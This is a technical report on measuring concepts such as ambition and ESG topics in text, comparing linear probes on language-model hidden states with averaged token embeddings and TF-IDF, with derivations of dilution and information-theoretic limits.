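# Measuring concept content in a language model from hidden states rather than averaged token embeddings

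## Tokens, hidden states and what it means to hold a concept

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the next piece of a text. To do this, it computes long lists of numbers, called vectors, for every piece it has already taken in, and a fairly simple statistical tool can recover a good deal about the text from them. Researchers can therefore use the model to judge, for example, whether a paragraph expresses ambition or how much of a company report concerns the environment. Older tools work on the surface of the text by counting words from a dictionary, sorting words into topics, or comparing word vectors. Hazenoot, Ren and Zohrehvand (2026), in *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations*, instead measured concepts from the internal vectors of several language models, which they left unchanged. Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *What are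 They Thinking?*, did something similar for ambition, investigation, democracy and envy.

A language model stores one fixed vector for each entry in its vocabulary. Averaging these vectors over the words of a text takes much less computation than running the model, but the average ignores word order. The vectors the model computes when it processes the text are often better, though this depends on exactly which vectors are compared.

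### One sentence through the model

A tokenizer, the program that cuts text into units from a fixed vocabulary, might cut the sentence "She wants the crown." into five tokens, one for each word and one for the full stop. It often splits rarer words into several tokens. The model then looks up each token in its embedding matrix, a table with one row per vocabulary entry. In Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta that supplies many of the figures below, each row has 4,096 numbers. This row is the static token embedding, and the one for "crown" is the same here as in "The dentist fitted a crown."

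The model now has five vectors and passes them through a stack of layers, 32 of them in Llama-3-8B. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe the standard design, the decoder-only transformer, as a running sum. Each layer contains an attention block and then a feed-forward block, and each block adds its output to the vector already there. For the token at position $i$:

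$$h_i^{(l+1)} = h_i^{(l)} + \text{attention}_i + \text{feed-forward}_i$$

The formula leaves out some rescaling that the model does before each block. It also doesn't show the order of operations, which *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) writes out in full. The feed-forward block takes the sum $h_i^{(l)} + \text{attention}_i$ as its input, so it works on what attention has just brought in.

Positions affect one another through attention. Each attention block consists of several heads. For a given position, a head computes weights that sum to one over that position and the earlier ones. It takes the weighted sum of their vectors, multiplies the result by a learned matrix and adds it to the vector at the current position. The weights depend on the vectors themselves, so they change from text to text. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*,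 treat moving information from one token's vector to another's as the basic function of a head. The feed-forward block handles each position separately, with one matrix, a nonlinear function and a second matrix.

In the first layer, the vector at "crown" can take in information from "She" and "wants". From the second layer on, the vectors it draws on already mix information from several tokens. After a few layers, the vector at "crown" can differ a great deal from the one in the sentence about the dentist, whereas the static embedding is the same in both sentences.

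The vector at each position depends only on the token there and the tokens before it. If the sentence had ended in "bill" instead of "crown", the vectors at "She", "wants" and "the" would not change in any layer. Only the last position, here the full stop, draws on the whole sentence.

The running vector at each position is the residual stream, and its value after a given layer is a hidden state (many papers say "activation"). A four-word sentence split into five tokens has 160 hidden states across 32 layers, or about 655,000 numbers. To reduce these to a usable measurement, researchers choose a layer and then pool, which means combining the vectors at all positions into one. After the last layer, the model turns the final vector into probabilities for the next token, and its basic training rewards that prediction. Nobody trained Llama-3-8B to label sentences by ambition, so if its hidden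 states do distinguish ambitious sentences, that is a by-product of learning to predict the next token.

Because every block only adds, a hidden state is the static embedding plus everything the blocks have added since. Elhage and colleagues infer that information stays in the stream unless a later block actively removes it, and they saw hints that some blocks do. Static embeddings and hidden states are therefore less distinct than their names suggest. A tool that detects ambition in the hidden state at "wants" may be responding to the sentence or just to the word "wants", whose embedding has been in the sum since before the first layer.

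The word "embedding" is also ambiguous. Abdelwahab and colleagues use it for the vectors at every layer. Elhage and colleagues avoid that usage because they believe a position's vector often devotes part of its space to other tokens. The "embedding baseline" of Hazenoot and colleagues is the output of Qwen-3-Embedding-8B, which is itself a language model, adapted to produce one vector per text, so a result against that baseline is not evidence about averaged static embeddings.

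Some recent models also have several residual vectors at each position instead of one. *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) describes a model in which each layer takes in a weighted combination of these parallel vectors, and a learned matrix mixes them from layer to layer, so they no longer carry over unchanged. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes a model with four parallel branches, which also replaces ordinary attention in three out of four layers with a fixed-size memory that it updates token by token. In models like these, "the hidden state at layer 12" could mean all the parallel vectors side by side or the single combination that the next block takes in, so anyone measuring it has to specify which. Llama-3-8B avoids this ambiguity because it has only one residual vector per position.

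### Labelled texts, a representation and a score

We can't tell whether a vector "contains" a concept such as ambition without specifying how to check. This report defines concept content as how well a representation of a text, such as an average of token embeddings or a hidden state, reveals whether the concept is present. We measure this by scoring the representations of a set of texts against labels for the concept. With graded labels, the score can also capture how strongly the concept is present.

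This definition depends heavily on the labels. For ambition, Abdelwahab and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o write 11,854 short texts in pairs that shared a sentence template. In one pair, Jake announces that he aims to reach a million followers this year, while Sarah posts that she needs the followers to see something. A separately prompted GPT-4o then relabelled every text, and the team kept only pairs whose two texts received different labels. They had refined the relabelling prompt until its results matched hand labels more than 90% of the time. The measurement therefore targets ambition as GPT-4o labels it, which is close but not identical to how the annotators label it. Hazenoot and colleagues used a dataset labelled entirely by humans. Three experts labelled 2,000 sentences from company reports and news for each of three topics, environmental, social and governance. Keywords alone would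 not have been enough, since a sentence containing "green" may be about a traffic light.

The usual tool for the scoring step is a linear probe. It multiplies each number in the vector by a learned weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold:

$$\text{score} = w \cdot h + b$$

Abdelwahab and colleagues convert the score to a value between 0 and 1 and count anything above 0.5 as "present". For Llama-3-8B, the score uses 4,096 weights. They fit the weights on 70 per cent of the texts, keep 10 per cent for validation and report accuracy on the remaining 20 per cent. Because the pairs are balanced, random guessing would be 50 per cent accurate.

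We weigh all the numbers together rather than look for one "ambition number" because single coordinates have no special standing. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole residual stream, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, without changing the model's behavior. A direction in the space can still mean something, and the weights $w$ specify one. Much of this work builds on the hypothesis that concepts correspond to directions.

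*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews probing and its weaknesses. One weakness affects what it means to say that a model "holds" a concept. *J-Space* (2026), a Hugging Face article explaining an Anthropic study of its Claude models, notes that a probe shows that information is decodable but doesn't establish that the model uses it. In the study, researchers gave Claude a Spanish passage and replaced its internal representation of Spanish with the one for French. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, Claude answered Victor Hugo, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote in fluent Spanish. The altered representation mattered for the first task and apparently not for the second, and a probe for "Spanish" could not have revealed this difference. Saying that a vector has concept content is therefore the weaker claim that someone with the right tool can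 recover the concept from it.

Accuracy is one way to score the recovery. Another comes from information theory. Entropy measures uncertainty in bits:

$$H(C) = -\sum_c p(c)\,\log_2 p(c)$$

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has only 0.47 bits, because one can mostly guess the result. Mutual information is the drop in uncertainty about one thing on learning another:

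$$I(C;Z) = H(C) - H(C \mid Z)$$

Suppose a friend reports how the fair coin fell. If the friend is always right, each report provides the full 1 bit of information. If the friend is right nine times in ten, whichever side came up, 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain, so each report provides 0.53 bits. Reports the friend makes up without looking provide no information.

The same reasoning applies when the label replaces the coin. In a balanced set of texts, the label has 1 bit of entropy, so no representation can provide more than 1 bit of information about it. A probe with 90 per cent accuracy, and errors spread evenly over both labels, provides about half a bit. The probe computes its output from the representation alone, so the representation must contain at least that much.

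The maximum is higher with more than two concepts. Nine equally likely concepts have an entropy of $\log_2 9$, or 3.17 bits. *Latent Introspection* (2026) injected one of nine concepts into a model's internal state and asked the model to pick it from a list. Under the best of 24 prompting conditions, the answers carried 1.66 bits about the injected concept, 52 per cent of the maximum. Accuracy varied widely between concepts. The model identified "programming" 99.9 per cent of the time but never identified "cats" or "bread".

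*A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (2023) applies the same quantity to representations, as the mutual information between a concept and a model's vectors. Computing it requires specifying how often each combination of concept and vector occurs. The paper takes those frequencies from text that the language model itself would generate, but allows other sources. The result in bits depends on the population of texts as well as the representation, so a vector that separates GPT-4o's tidy pairs may do worse on annual reports.

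Hidden states are vectors of 4,096 real numbers that hardly ever repeat, so their frequencies cannot be tabulated directly. *Learning is Forgetting* (2026) therefore quantises the vectors, mapping each to one of a finite set of codes, and then subtracts one entropy from another as in the formula above. Mutual information does not measure how hard the information is to extract, whereas usable information counts only the part that a stated class of tools, such as linear probes, can extract.

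### Two choices that usually change together

Anyone who represents a text by a single vector makes two decisions. One is whether to use static embeddings or hidden states. The other is whether to average over all positions or to take a single position, normally the last, since only the last has received information from the whole text. The two decisions give four combinations. Abdelwahab and colleagues tested all four for ambition in Llama-3-8B, with a probe of the same size each time:

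| | Average over all positions | Last position only |
|---|---|---|
| **Static token embeddings** | The bag-of-words average: 87% accuracy | The fixed vector of the final token: close to 50% |
| **Hidden states** | The mean over one layer: above the last position at most layers | The hidden state at the final token: 81% after layer 1, 91% after layer 15 |

People who compare "the residual stream" with "a bag of words" usually mean the bottom right cell and the top left, which score 91 and 87 per cent on these texts. That comparison changes both the type of vector and whether it is averaged over all tokens or taken from the last one, so the four-point difference does not isolate the effect of running half of an eight-billion-parameter model. At the last token, switching from static embeddings to hidden states raises accuracy by about 40 points. Much of that gain reflects how poor the starting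 point is, because the final token is often a full stop or a quotation mark, whose fixed vector could hardly carry any information about ambition. Averaging the static embeddings instead of using only the last one raises accuracy by some 37 points before the model has done any computation.

Comparing the averages is the fairer test of what the model's computation adds, because both use every token. In that comparison the hidden states start from 87 per cent. Their average also beats the last position at most layers, so the usual diagonal comparison, which takes hidden states from the last position, if anything understates their performance. These results are for texts of one to three sentences, which contain little irrelevant material to dilute an average.

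At the last position, the single round of attention in layer 1 raises the result from near chance to 81 per cent, still below the plain average of token embeddings. Someone who had picked that layer would have reported, from the same model and texts, that the bag of words beats the residual stream. One pass through the model produces the vectors for all four cells, so filling in the missing ones takes little extra work.

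## What averaging token embeddings keeps and loses

For a text with tokens $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and an embedding table $e$, the bag-of-words average is

$$\bar{e} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e(x_i)$$

A sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms. The sentences "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" each contain "the" twice and "dog", "bit" and "man" once, so both have the average

$$\bar{e} = \tfrac{1}{5}\big(2\,e(\text{the}) + e(\text{dog}) + e(\text{bit}) + e(\text{man})\big)$$

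No method can recover who bit whom from the averaged vector, because it is the same for both sentences. Some models add a position vector to each token embedding before the first layer, but this doesn't restore the word order in the average, because positions one to five add the same total to both sentences.

The problem is the same for ambition. "The assistant wanted the manager's job" describes an ambitious person. Swapping "assistant" and "manager" gives a sentence about someone who wants a less senior job, but the average stays the same because the tokens are the same.

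### A word list with weights

A linear probe on the average is simpler than it looks. Because the average is a sum, the probe's score splits into one term per token:

$$w \cdot \bar{e} + b = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(w \cdot e(x_i) + b\big)$$

The probe gives each token in the vocabulary a fixed score and averages the scores of the tokens in a text, much like older dictionary methods. A token's contribution doesn't depend on its neighbors, except through the division by the number of tokens, $n$.

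A linear probe on averaged token embeddings gives each token a fixed score, so it can't handle negation in general. Suppose annotators label "She is ambitious" and "She is not content" as ambitious, but not "She is not ambitious" or "She is content". The probe can classify "She is not ambitious" correctly only if "not" scores below the threshold, and "She is not content" only if "not" scores above it, so it must get at least one of the four sentences wrong. A nonlinear classifier could get all four right because their averages differ, but it still couldn't distinguish "She is ambitious, not content" from "She is content, not ambitious", which have identical averages.

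Word sense causes a milder version of the problem. The table has one row for "drive", whether the text is about a determined salesman or a faulty laptop. Nearby words often compensate, because "laptop" can lower the ambition score and "salesman" can raise it. But each word changes the score by a fixed amount, so the probe can't learn to count "drive" only when a person has it. It may therefore give "The salesman replaced the faulty drive" a fairly high ambition score.

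Implied concepts are even harder to measure. "Before the director had finished her farewell cake, he had measured her office for his desk" contains no word that has much to do with ambition. The reader infers ambition from the timing and from whose office it is, but the same words without their order could equally describe an office move.

These failures matter less often than one might expect. *Extracting Sentence Embeddings from Pretrained Transformer Models* (2024) points out that most tasks don't rely on word order, and that order-sensitive elements such as double negations are generally rare. Averaged embeddings can therefore do well on a dataset overall but fail badly on particular sentences in it.

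### The meaning already in the table

Averaging static embeddings is useful only if they carry some meaning before later layers process them. Grindrod and Grindrod (2025), in *Word Meanings in Transformer Language Models*, tested this on RoBERTa-base, an open language model much smaller than Llama-3-8B. They sorted its 50,265 static embeddings, each with 768 numbers, into 200 clusters with k-means, an algorithm that groups nearby vectors. They then read through the clusters and set aside 74 as uninteresting, mostly symbols and word fragments or tiny clusters around one word. Another 67 clearly grouped words by meaning, including clusters of body parts, family relations, financial terms and sports. Other clusters followed grammar or spelling, such as words ending in "-ing".

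People who look for themes in word lists tend to find them, so the pair added a statistical test. They used published ratings of thousands of words on five measures: pleasantness, concreteness, tabooness, the age at which people learn the word, and iconicity (how far its form resembles its meaning). For each cluster, they compared the spread of ratings with that of 100,000 random sets of the same size. One cluster, which included "horrible" and "disgusting", had 340 words with a pleasantness rating. About 79 per cent of these scored below 4, on ratings that run from 1 to just under 9, compared with 18 per cent of all rated words in the vocabulary. Of the 200 clusters, 73 differed from chance on at least one measure, most often concreteness (60 clusters).

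Grindrod and Grindrod also caution that a cluster may reflect some property that merely correlates with the rating, and they doubt their iconicity result. They found that, across the whole vocabulary, a word's cluster reveals little about its pleasantness, because most clusters are neutral. The token embedding table carries meaning unevenly, and a concept that no group of words expresses may have no region of its own.

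The clustering gives averaged embeddings an advantage over a plain word list for measuring concepts. If a probe has learned a high score for "promotion" and the row for "career" lies nearby, "career" will probably score high too, even if it never occurred in the training texts. Topic words can therefore reveal a concept, which helps explain why averaged embeddings did so well on the ambition texts of Abdelwahab and colleagues. The two texts in each pair follow the same template but use different words, and the team acknowledges that subtle patterns beyond sentence structure may leak the label.

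*Extracting Sentence Embeddings from Pretrained Transformer Models* notes that the average also retains some information about the length of a text. This is probably because the peculiarities of single words cancel out in a long text, leaving something close to the average of the language. If the ambitious texts in a dataset are longer than the others, a probe can appear to detect ambition by detecting length.

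### Dilution

Even when a text contains the right words, there may be too few to show up in the average. In a simple model of this, the probe gives each token a score, and in a text that expresses the concept, $m$ of the $n$ tokens score $u$ higher than they otherwise would. Each token's score also varies randomly and independently, with standard deviation $s$.

The $m$ signal tokens raise the sum by $mu$ and the average by $mu/n$. The variances of the $n$ independent noise terms add up to $ns^2$, and dividing the sum by $n$ divides its variance by $n^2$. The noise in the average therefore has a standard deviation of $s/\sqrt{n}$. The signal-to-noise ratio is

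$$\frac{mu/n}{s/\sqrt{n}} = \frac{m\,u}{s\sqrt{n}}$$

As an illustration with values that don't come from any model, suppose three tokens carry the signal and each stands out by twice the noise, so $m = 3$ and $u = 2s$. The ratio is then 1.55 in a text of 15 tokens and 0.24 in a text of 600. If the noise follows a bell curve, half the texts express the concept and the threshold sits halfway between the two groups, these ratios correspond to about 78 and 55 per cent accuracy.

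The formula also shows that length does not lower the ratio if the share of signal tokens stays the same. If one token in five carries the signal in the long text as well, $m$ is 120 and the ratio rises to 9.8. To match the short text's 1.55, the long text needs about 19 signal tokens, roughly six times as many in a text 40 times as long. Averaging therefore suits an essay about ambition but not a long report with one ambitious sentence.

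Assuming independent noise makes the average look more reliable than it is. A story set in a kitchen has kitchen words throughout, and if those words happen to raise the score, the error in the average shrinks more slowly than $s/\sqrt{n}$.

Giving common words less weight can reduce the noise. *When Do Discourse Markers Affect Computational Sentence Understanding?* (2023) tested one such method, smooth inverse frequency, which multiplies each word's vector by $a/(a + p)$, where $p$ is the word's share of ordinary text. With the paper's value of $a = 0.0003$, a word that makes up 5 per cent of text keeps 0.6 per cent of its weight, while a word that occurs once in a million keeps nearly all of it. This addresses the complaint that uninformative words crowd out essential ones, but the result is still a sum, so it ignores word order as the plain average does.

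The derivation also applies to hidden states, since replacing $e(x_i)$ with the hidden state $h_i$ leaves the formula the same. In 32-sentence stories with ambition in only two sentences, Abdelwahab and colleagues found that a running mean of layer-13 hidden states diluted the concept too. However, the number of positions that carry the signal can differ in hidden states, because attention copies information from one position to another.

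### Which words take in context

In "The assistant wanted the manager's job", the vector at "job" can include information about both the manager, whose job it is, and the assistant, who wants it. The feed-forward block can respond to this combination, which a sum of separate word scores can't do. In "The manager wanted the assistant's job", the vector at "job" will be different. The mean of the hidden states therefore depends on word order, because the model combines information across tokens before the averaging.

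This mixing is uneven. Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels*, studied it in ten language models, from BERT-Base to the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3. They first estimated how much information a word carries by itself by putting each of 800 words into 150 questions, one of which asks for the gender of whatever the word refers to, and measuring how far each word moved the model's answer from the average over all 800. Specific words, such as the names of famous people, moved the answers more than vague or common ones.

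They then placed each word in the same 128 sentence templates and compared the hidden states at that word across the templates. A state that barely changes from one sentence to the next reflects little context. In most layers of most models, the states changed more for words with little information of their own than for information-rich words. The pattern remained when they removed ungrammatical sentences. It also remained when they kept only words of exactly two tokens, so the number of tokens in a word doesn't explain it.

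The transfer is also selective. The researchers gave the model two words in sequence, such as "Newton, he", saved the hidden state at "he" and inserted it into other prompts in place of the usual one. They used the size of the change in the model's answers to measure how much information "he" had received from the earlier word. Male names altered "he" more than "she", and nouns for people and animals altered "who" more than "which". In one attention head of Llama 3.2-1B, "pumpkin" drew on an earlier "Halloween", which the researchers interpret as shifting its meaning from the vegetable to a Halloween pumpkin. Removing one component of that head's weights weakened the link. A static embedding table cannot adjust a word's meaning in this way.

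Pronouns and other vague words are mostly noise in a bag-of-words average, but their hidden states tend to collect context. The dilution formula shows how much this could help. Suppose that in the text of 15 tokens, the three signal tokens stand out by $2s$ as before, and attention adds a half-strength signal of $s$ to five more. The total signal rises from $6s$ to $11s$, and the signal-to-noise ratio from 1.55 to 2.84. This illustration is generous, since attention also copies irrelevant material and makes the noise at different positions alike. Cho and colleagues measured effects on a model's answers to general questions and didn't test whether a concept such as ambition spreads in this way.

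### No more information than the tokens hold

There is a firm limit on what all this computation can achieve. A model with fixed weights computes its hidden states from the tokens and nothing else. Write $C$ for the concept label, $X$ for the token sequence and $H$ for all the hidden states together. A standard result of information theory, the data-processing inequality, then gives

$$I(C;H) \le I(C;X)$$

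The tokens are at least as informative as the hidden states, because anyone who has the tokens could run the model and obtain the hidden states. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) applied this argument to the language model BERT and concluded that it makes no sense to look for more syntax in its vectors than in the sentence itself.

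A language model's weights contain a great deal of useful knowledge about words and the world, but this knowledge doesn't increase the mutual information between a text and its label. The weights are the same for every text, so they can't reveal which label a particular text has. Mutual information also assumes an ideal reader who already knows how texts and labels go together and has unlimited time, so the model's knowledge wouldn't help that reader.

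Hidden states also lose very little. Pimentel and colleagues assumed that different texts always produce different vectors. If so, the text can in principle be recovered from the vectors, and the inequality becomes an equality. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved a strong version of this assumption for decoder-only transformers. With random starting weights and ordinary training, different texts have different hidden states at the last position with probability one. They also compared the last-position states of 100,000 texts, about five billion pairs, and found no collisions, which they defined as two states less than 0.000001 apart. The closest pair in Llama-3.1-8B was 0.001 apart after the first layer and 0.620 apart after the last. So a single hidden state identifies the entire text, at least in principle. In practice,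 their algorithm recovered 20-token texts perfectly from GPT-2 Small, but it used the hidden states at every position. They leave efficient recovery from the last position alone to future work.

A similar argument applies to the bag-of-words average. In exact arithmetic, two texts with different proportions of tokens will almost surely have different averages. The average then determines the bag, meaning each token's share of the text, and loses the order. Call the bag $B$. The information in the text splits into two parts:

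$$I(C;X) = I(C;B) + I(C;X \mid B)$$

The term $I(C;B)$ is the information the words give about the concept regardless of order, and $I(C;X \mid B)$ is the information their order adds, given the words. If a collection contains only the two sentences about the assistant and the manager, in equal numbers, the bag provides no information about ambition and the order provides the full 1 bit. For a concept such as sport, the words alone would be enough to identify the concept in most cases, and their order would add almost nothing.

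If a probe does better on hidden states than on the average, then, there are only two possible sources for the gain. One is information in the order, which the average discarded. The other is information that the bag already contained but that a simple probe couldn't get at until the model had rearranged it. (With the rounded numbers that computers use, a long average may also lose some of the bag itself.)

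*Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) explains why rearranging information can make it more useful. An encrypted document and its readable version provide the same mutual information about the document's topic, because an ideal reader could break the code, but the readable version is more useful. The paper therefore measures usable information, which computation can increase. By the same reasoning, if a probe finds no ambition in a hidden state, the concept may still be present in a form the probe can't read.

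A vector can contain information that is hard to extract. Pimentel and colleagues compared BERT's vectors with fastText, a table of static word vectors, for labelling parts of speech in eleven languages. BERT gave the better estimate in only five. In Basque, it left 0.36 bits of uncertainty and fastText left 0.29. BERT's vector at a word determines the word, so in theory BERT can't do worse. They attribute the shortfall to the difficulty of learning that mapping from limited data. On grammatical relations, where context matters more, BERT did better in all eleven languages, and in English it reduced the remaining uncertainty from 1.00 to 0.45 bits. These results are for labelling single words with an older model, so the figures don't carry over to measuring ambition in a paragraph.

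The Basque result also points to a flaw in subtracting one accuracy from another. A hidden state could represent exactly the information that static embeddings lack, and little else, and still score below them. Hewitt and colleagues therefore train one probe on the static embedding and the hidden state together, then subtract the score of a probe trained only on the static embedding. In RoBERTa, the usual comparison suggested that part-of-speech information fades in the later layers, but their method showed that only the portion also available from static embeddings fades. For sentiment, the closest of their five labels to a concept such as ambition, their method did not change the results.

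Training on next-token prediction doesn't guarantee that the right information will be easy to read from a hidden state. *LLM-based Embeddings* (2026) considers two sentences with different meanings that both break off at "the deal was". Because "done" or "complete" is likely to follow in both, their final vectors may lie close together. The vectors will still differ, according to a result from Nikolaou and colleagues, but the difference may be too small for a probe to learn from.

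Hidden states can also fail to capture who did what to whom, as in the example of the dog and the man. *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?* (Denning, Guo and colleagues, 2025) compared sentence representations in four language models. Similarity between representations reflected the sentences' syntax, whereas people's similarity judgments also reflect whether the same party acted in both sentences. The paper found little evidence of these roles in any subset of hidden units, though some attention heads captured them robustly. A probe on hidden states may therefore be unable to tell the ambitious assistant from the tired manager. This can be tested for a given model and concept using pairs of sentences with the same tokens and opposite labels. Averaged embeddings score exactly 50 per cent on such pairs, so any higher score from hidden states must come from word order.

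## Tests of averaged embeddings against hidden states

Abdelwahab and colleagues, at the University of Toronto, also built their test from pairs of texts, but the texts in each pair use different words, so their averaged embeddings can differ too. For sentence templates, the team took 30,000 passages of one to three sentences from Project Gutenberg, a library of free e-books. Besides the texts for ambition, they made 8,296 for investigation, 10,270 for democracy and 15,350 for envy. They removed any pair that contained the concept's name or a close synonym, such as "aspire" for ambition, so a probe can't succeed by detecting that one word.

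The instructions for writing the texts without the concept happen to favor a bag-of-words method. GPT-4o was told to make these texts irrelevant to the concept and not to express even its opposite, so they should contain few sentences like "She is not ambitious", where giving each token a fixed score fails. In one ambition pair, the first text is about a startup founder who turns out to be an innovator, and the second is about a gallery visitor who turns out to be an elderly man who curates historical artifacts. The words alone are enough to tell which text is about ambition. The texts on which averaged embeddings scored 87 per cent therefore suited that method, and it would probably do worse on texts that mention ambition in order to deny it.

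The team trained linear probes at every layer of seven open models: Llama-3-8B, two Gemma 2 models from Google and four Qwen2.5 models from Alibaba. They trained five probes per layer from different random starts and averaged the results. For two of the models, these are the accuracies at the last position, in per cent:

| | Ambition | Investigation | Democracy | Envy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, layer 1 | 81 | 83 | 79 | 84 |
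| Llama-3-8B, layer 15 | 91 | 90 | 96 | 95 |
| Llama-3-8B, layer 32 (last) | 92 | 92 | 95 | 94 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, layer 1 | 69 | 74 | 68 | 71 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, layer 15 | 89 | 89 | 95 | 90 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, layer 24 (last) | 89 | 90 | 95 | 87 |

Before any layer has run, the last position in Llama scores close to 50 per cent for ambition and the other three concepts. By layer 15, the half-billion-parameter Qwen model scores within five points of a model sixteen times its size, so any gain from using hidden states on these texts does not require a large model.

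For ambition, Llama's layer-15 score is four points above the 87 per cent for averaged embeddings. The test set has about 2,370 texts, which puts the sampling error of each figure below one point, so the gap is probably real but not large. The same comparison can't be made for democracy, where the hidden-state score is 96 per cent, because the paper shows the averaged-embedding results for other concepts and models only as plots and describes the patterns as similar. Democracy may score higher than ambition because its texts contain more telltale words. The team asked GPT-4o to minimize keywords such as "vote" and "representative" rather than avoid them.

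The quality of the labels matters at this level of accuracy. GPT-4o's labels for democracy matched those of a single human annotator on 92 per cent of 600 texts. A probe with 96 per cent accuracy thus agrees with GPT-4o more often than GPT-4o agreed with the annotator, although the two figures come from different samples. The evidence for the ambition labels is stronger. Four annotators labelled 397 texts, and GPT-4o matched 98 per cent of the 360 with clear labels. The annotators were students, and the team acknowledges that some of the texts were quite subjective.

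### What the controls rule out

The team ran controls to check whether the probes' accuracy came from their own learning rather than from the hidden states. They trained probes on random labels, or on hidden states that the model had computed from random tokens, and tested them on the real texts. Accuracy dropped to around 50 per cent at every layer of every model, so the probes depend on real information in the hidden states. The random-token control can't establish that they depend on more than the words, because random tokens remove the words along with everything else.

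The team also tested smaller probes using principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. These probes received only a hidden state's coordinates along the first 20, 40 or 80 of these directions. On ambition at Llama's layer 15, a probe using 80 coordinates was 80 per cent accurate, against 91 per cent for one using all 4,096. The first 80 directions therefore contain most, but not all, of the information the probe uses.

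One result from these small probes is odd. On democracy at Llama's layer 1, the probe with 80 numbers got 88 per cent and the probe with all 4,096 got only 79. This can't reflect missing information. Let $U$ be the matrix of the 80 directions and $\mu$ the mean that the analysis subtracts. Whatever weights $v$ and constant $c$ the small probe learns, its score is

$$v \cdot U^\top(h - \mu) + c = (Uv)\cdot h + c'$$

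for some constant $c'$. The right-hand side is an ordinary linear probe on the full hidden state, so the large probe could have copied the small one. Its training just didn't find those weights. The first-layer figures for democracy are therefore too low, by at least 9 points in Llama and 11 in the smallest Qwen model. For ambition, the small probe reached 82 per cent at Llama's layer 1, so there the averaged embeddings still win.

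### Sentences from company reports

Hazenoot and colleagues, at Leiden University, used real sentences and human labels. They have no baseline of averaged static embeddings, and their probes skip the earliest layer. Their closest substitute is TF-IDF, which represents a sentence by its word counts and gives less weight to words that occur in many sentences. They also counted pairs of adjacent words, which captures a little word order because "not ambitious" can get its own weight. But TF-IDF treats "promotion" and "career" as unrelated, whereas the static embeddings of these words may be close together. Averaged embeddings could do better or worse than TF-IDF on these sentences.

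The team probed four models: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-3-8B, Qwen-3-14B and Gemma-4-31B-it. A linear probe at each layer scores the sentence, and a second linear classifier combines the scores, so the results are for nearly all layers together rather than for one. The table shows accuracy in per cent. Its top row gives the accuracy of always answering "no", which is high because most sentences don't concern the topic.

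| | Environmental | Social | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "no" | 67.1 | 59.8 | 73.1 |
| TF-IDF | 88.3 | 86.5 | 85.6 |
| Qwen-3-Embedding-8B | 94.3 | 92.5 | 83.6 |
| Best linear probe on hidden states | 95.1 | 92.2 | 86.4 |
| Best fine-tuned classifier | 95.7 | 93.4 | 89.7 |

The best probe beats TF-IDF by 6.8, 5.7 and 0.8 points. In 2,000 environmental sentences, the 6.8-point gain reduces errors from 234 to about 98. In 2,000 governance sentences, the 0.8-point gain reduces them only from 288 to 272, which hardly justifies running a language model.

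Even those 16 sentences are doubtful. The 86.4 per cent is the best of twelve runs, from four models with three ways of pooling each. With the pooling that did best on validation data, the four models scored between 85.9 and 86.3. TF-IDF's accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.8 points across the five parts of the data used for testing, as large as the whole gap. The probes do slightly better on the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a sentence about the topic scores higher than one that isn't. The four models had AUCs of 0.909 to 0.913, and TF-IDF had 0.894.

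Poorer labels may explain part of the governance result, but they can't explain all of it, because the fine-tuned classifiers reached 89.7 per cent on the same labels. All three annotators agreed on 87 per cent of the governance sentences, the lowest share of the three topics, and the team found high-confidence errors on sentences whose labels are arguable.

Not all word-based methods do well. A dictionary of 16 governance terms found only 7 per cent of the governance sentences, whereas TF-IDF found 61 per cent. Both ignore most of the word order, but only TF-IDF used weights that a classifier learned from labelled sentences. A probe on averaged embeddings gets its scores the same way.

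The dedicated embedding model, Qwen-3-Embedding-8B, performs about as well as the probes. On governance, its AUC of 0.918 is higher than that of any of the four probes, so it ranks the sentences at least as well. Its classifications there look worse because its classifier gave extra weight to the rarer label, which lowered the threshold for a positive answer. It found 83 per cent of the governance sentences, but about a third of its positive answers were wrong.

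Hazenoot and colleagues put the most emphasis on another comparison, between the probes and the model's own answers. They asked each model whether a sentence was about the topic and compared the probabilities of "yes" and "no". On the same 500 test sentences, probes trained on 1,000 labelled sentences did better than these answers in all twelve combinations of model and topic, by 6.1 points on average. Nine of the twelve differences were significant after correction for multiple testing. The team takes this as evidence that the hidden states contain information that doesn't appear in the model's response.

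That may be right, but the comparison is uneven. The probe learned from 1,000 examples how the annotators apply the concept, while the model had only a definition. On governance, Llama's own answer scored 82.0 per cent, while its probe scored 79.5 per cent with 100 labels and 87.6 per cent with all 1,000. Across all twelve combinations, the probe scored at least as well as the model's answer in eight with 100 labels and in eleven with 250. Some of the probe's advantage therefore comes from the labels rather than from anything hidden in the model. The probe is still the better tool for someone who has a few hundred labelled sentences.

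The plain linear probe beat the best direction from the Recursive Feature Machine in all twelve combinations, by 4.3 points on average. The team had expected the Recursive Feature Machine to perform best. It is a more elaborate way of reading the hidden states, which trains a nonlinear predictor and extracts the directions that matter most to its predictions.

### The effect of the prompt

In the Leiden experiments, the models processed each sentence together with a fixed text, which the team calls a wrapper. The wrapper usually defined the topic and ended with a question, such as whether the sentence discusses governance. The last position is therefore at the end of a question about the concept, whereas in the Toronto experiments it is at the end of the text itself.

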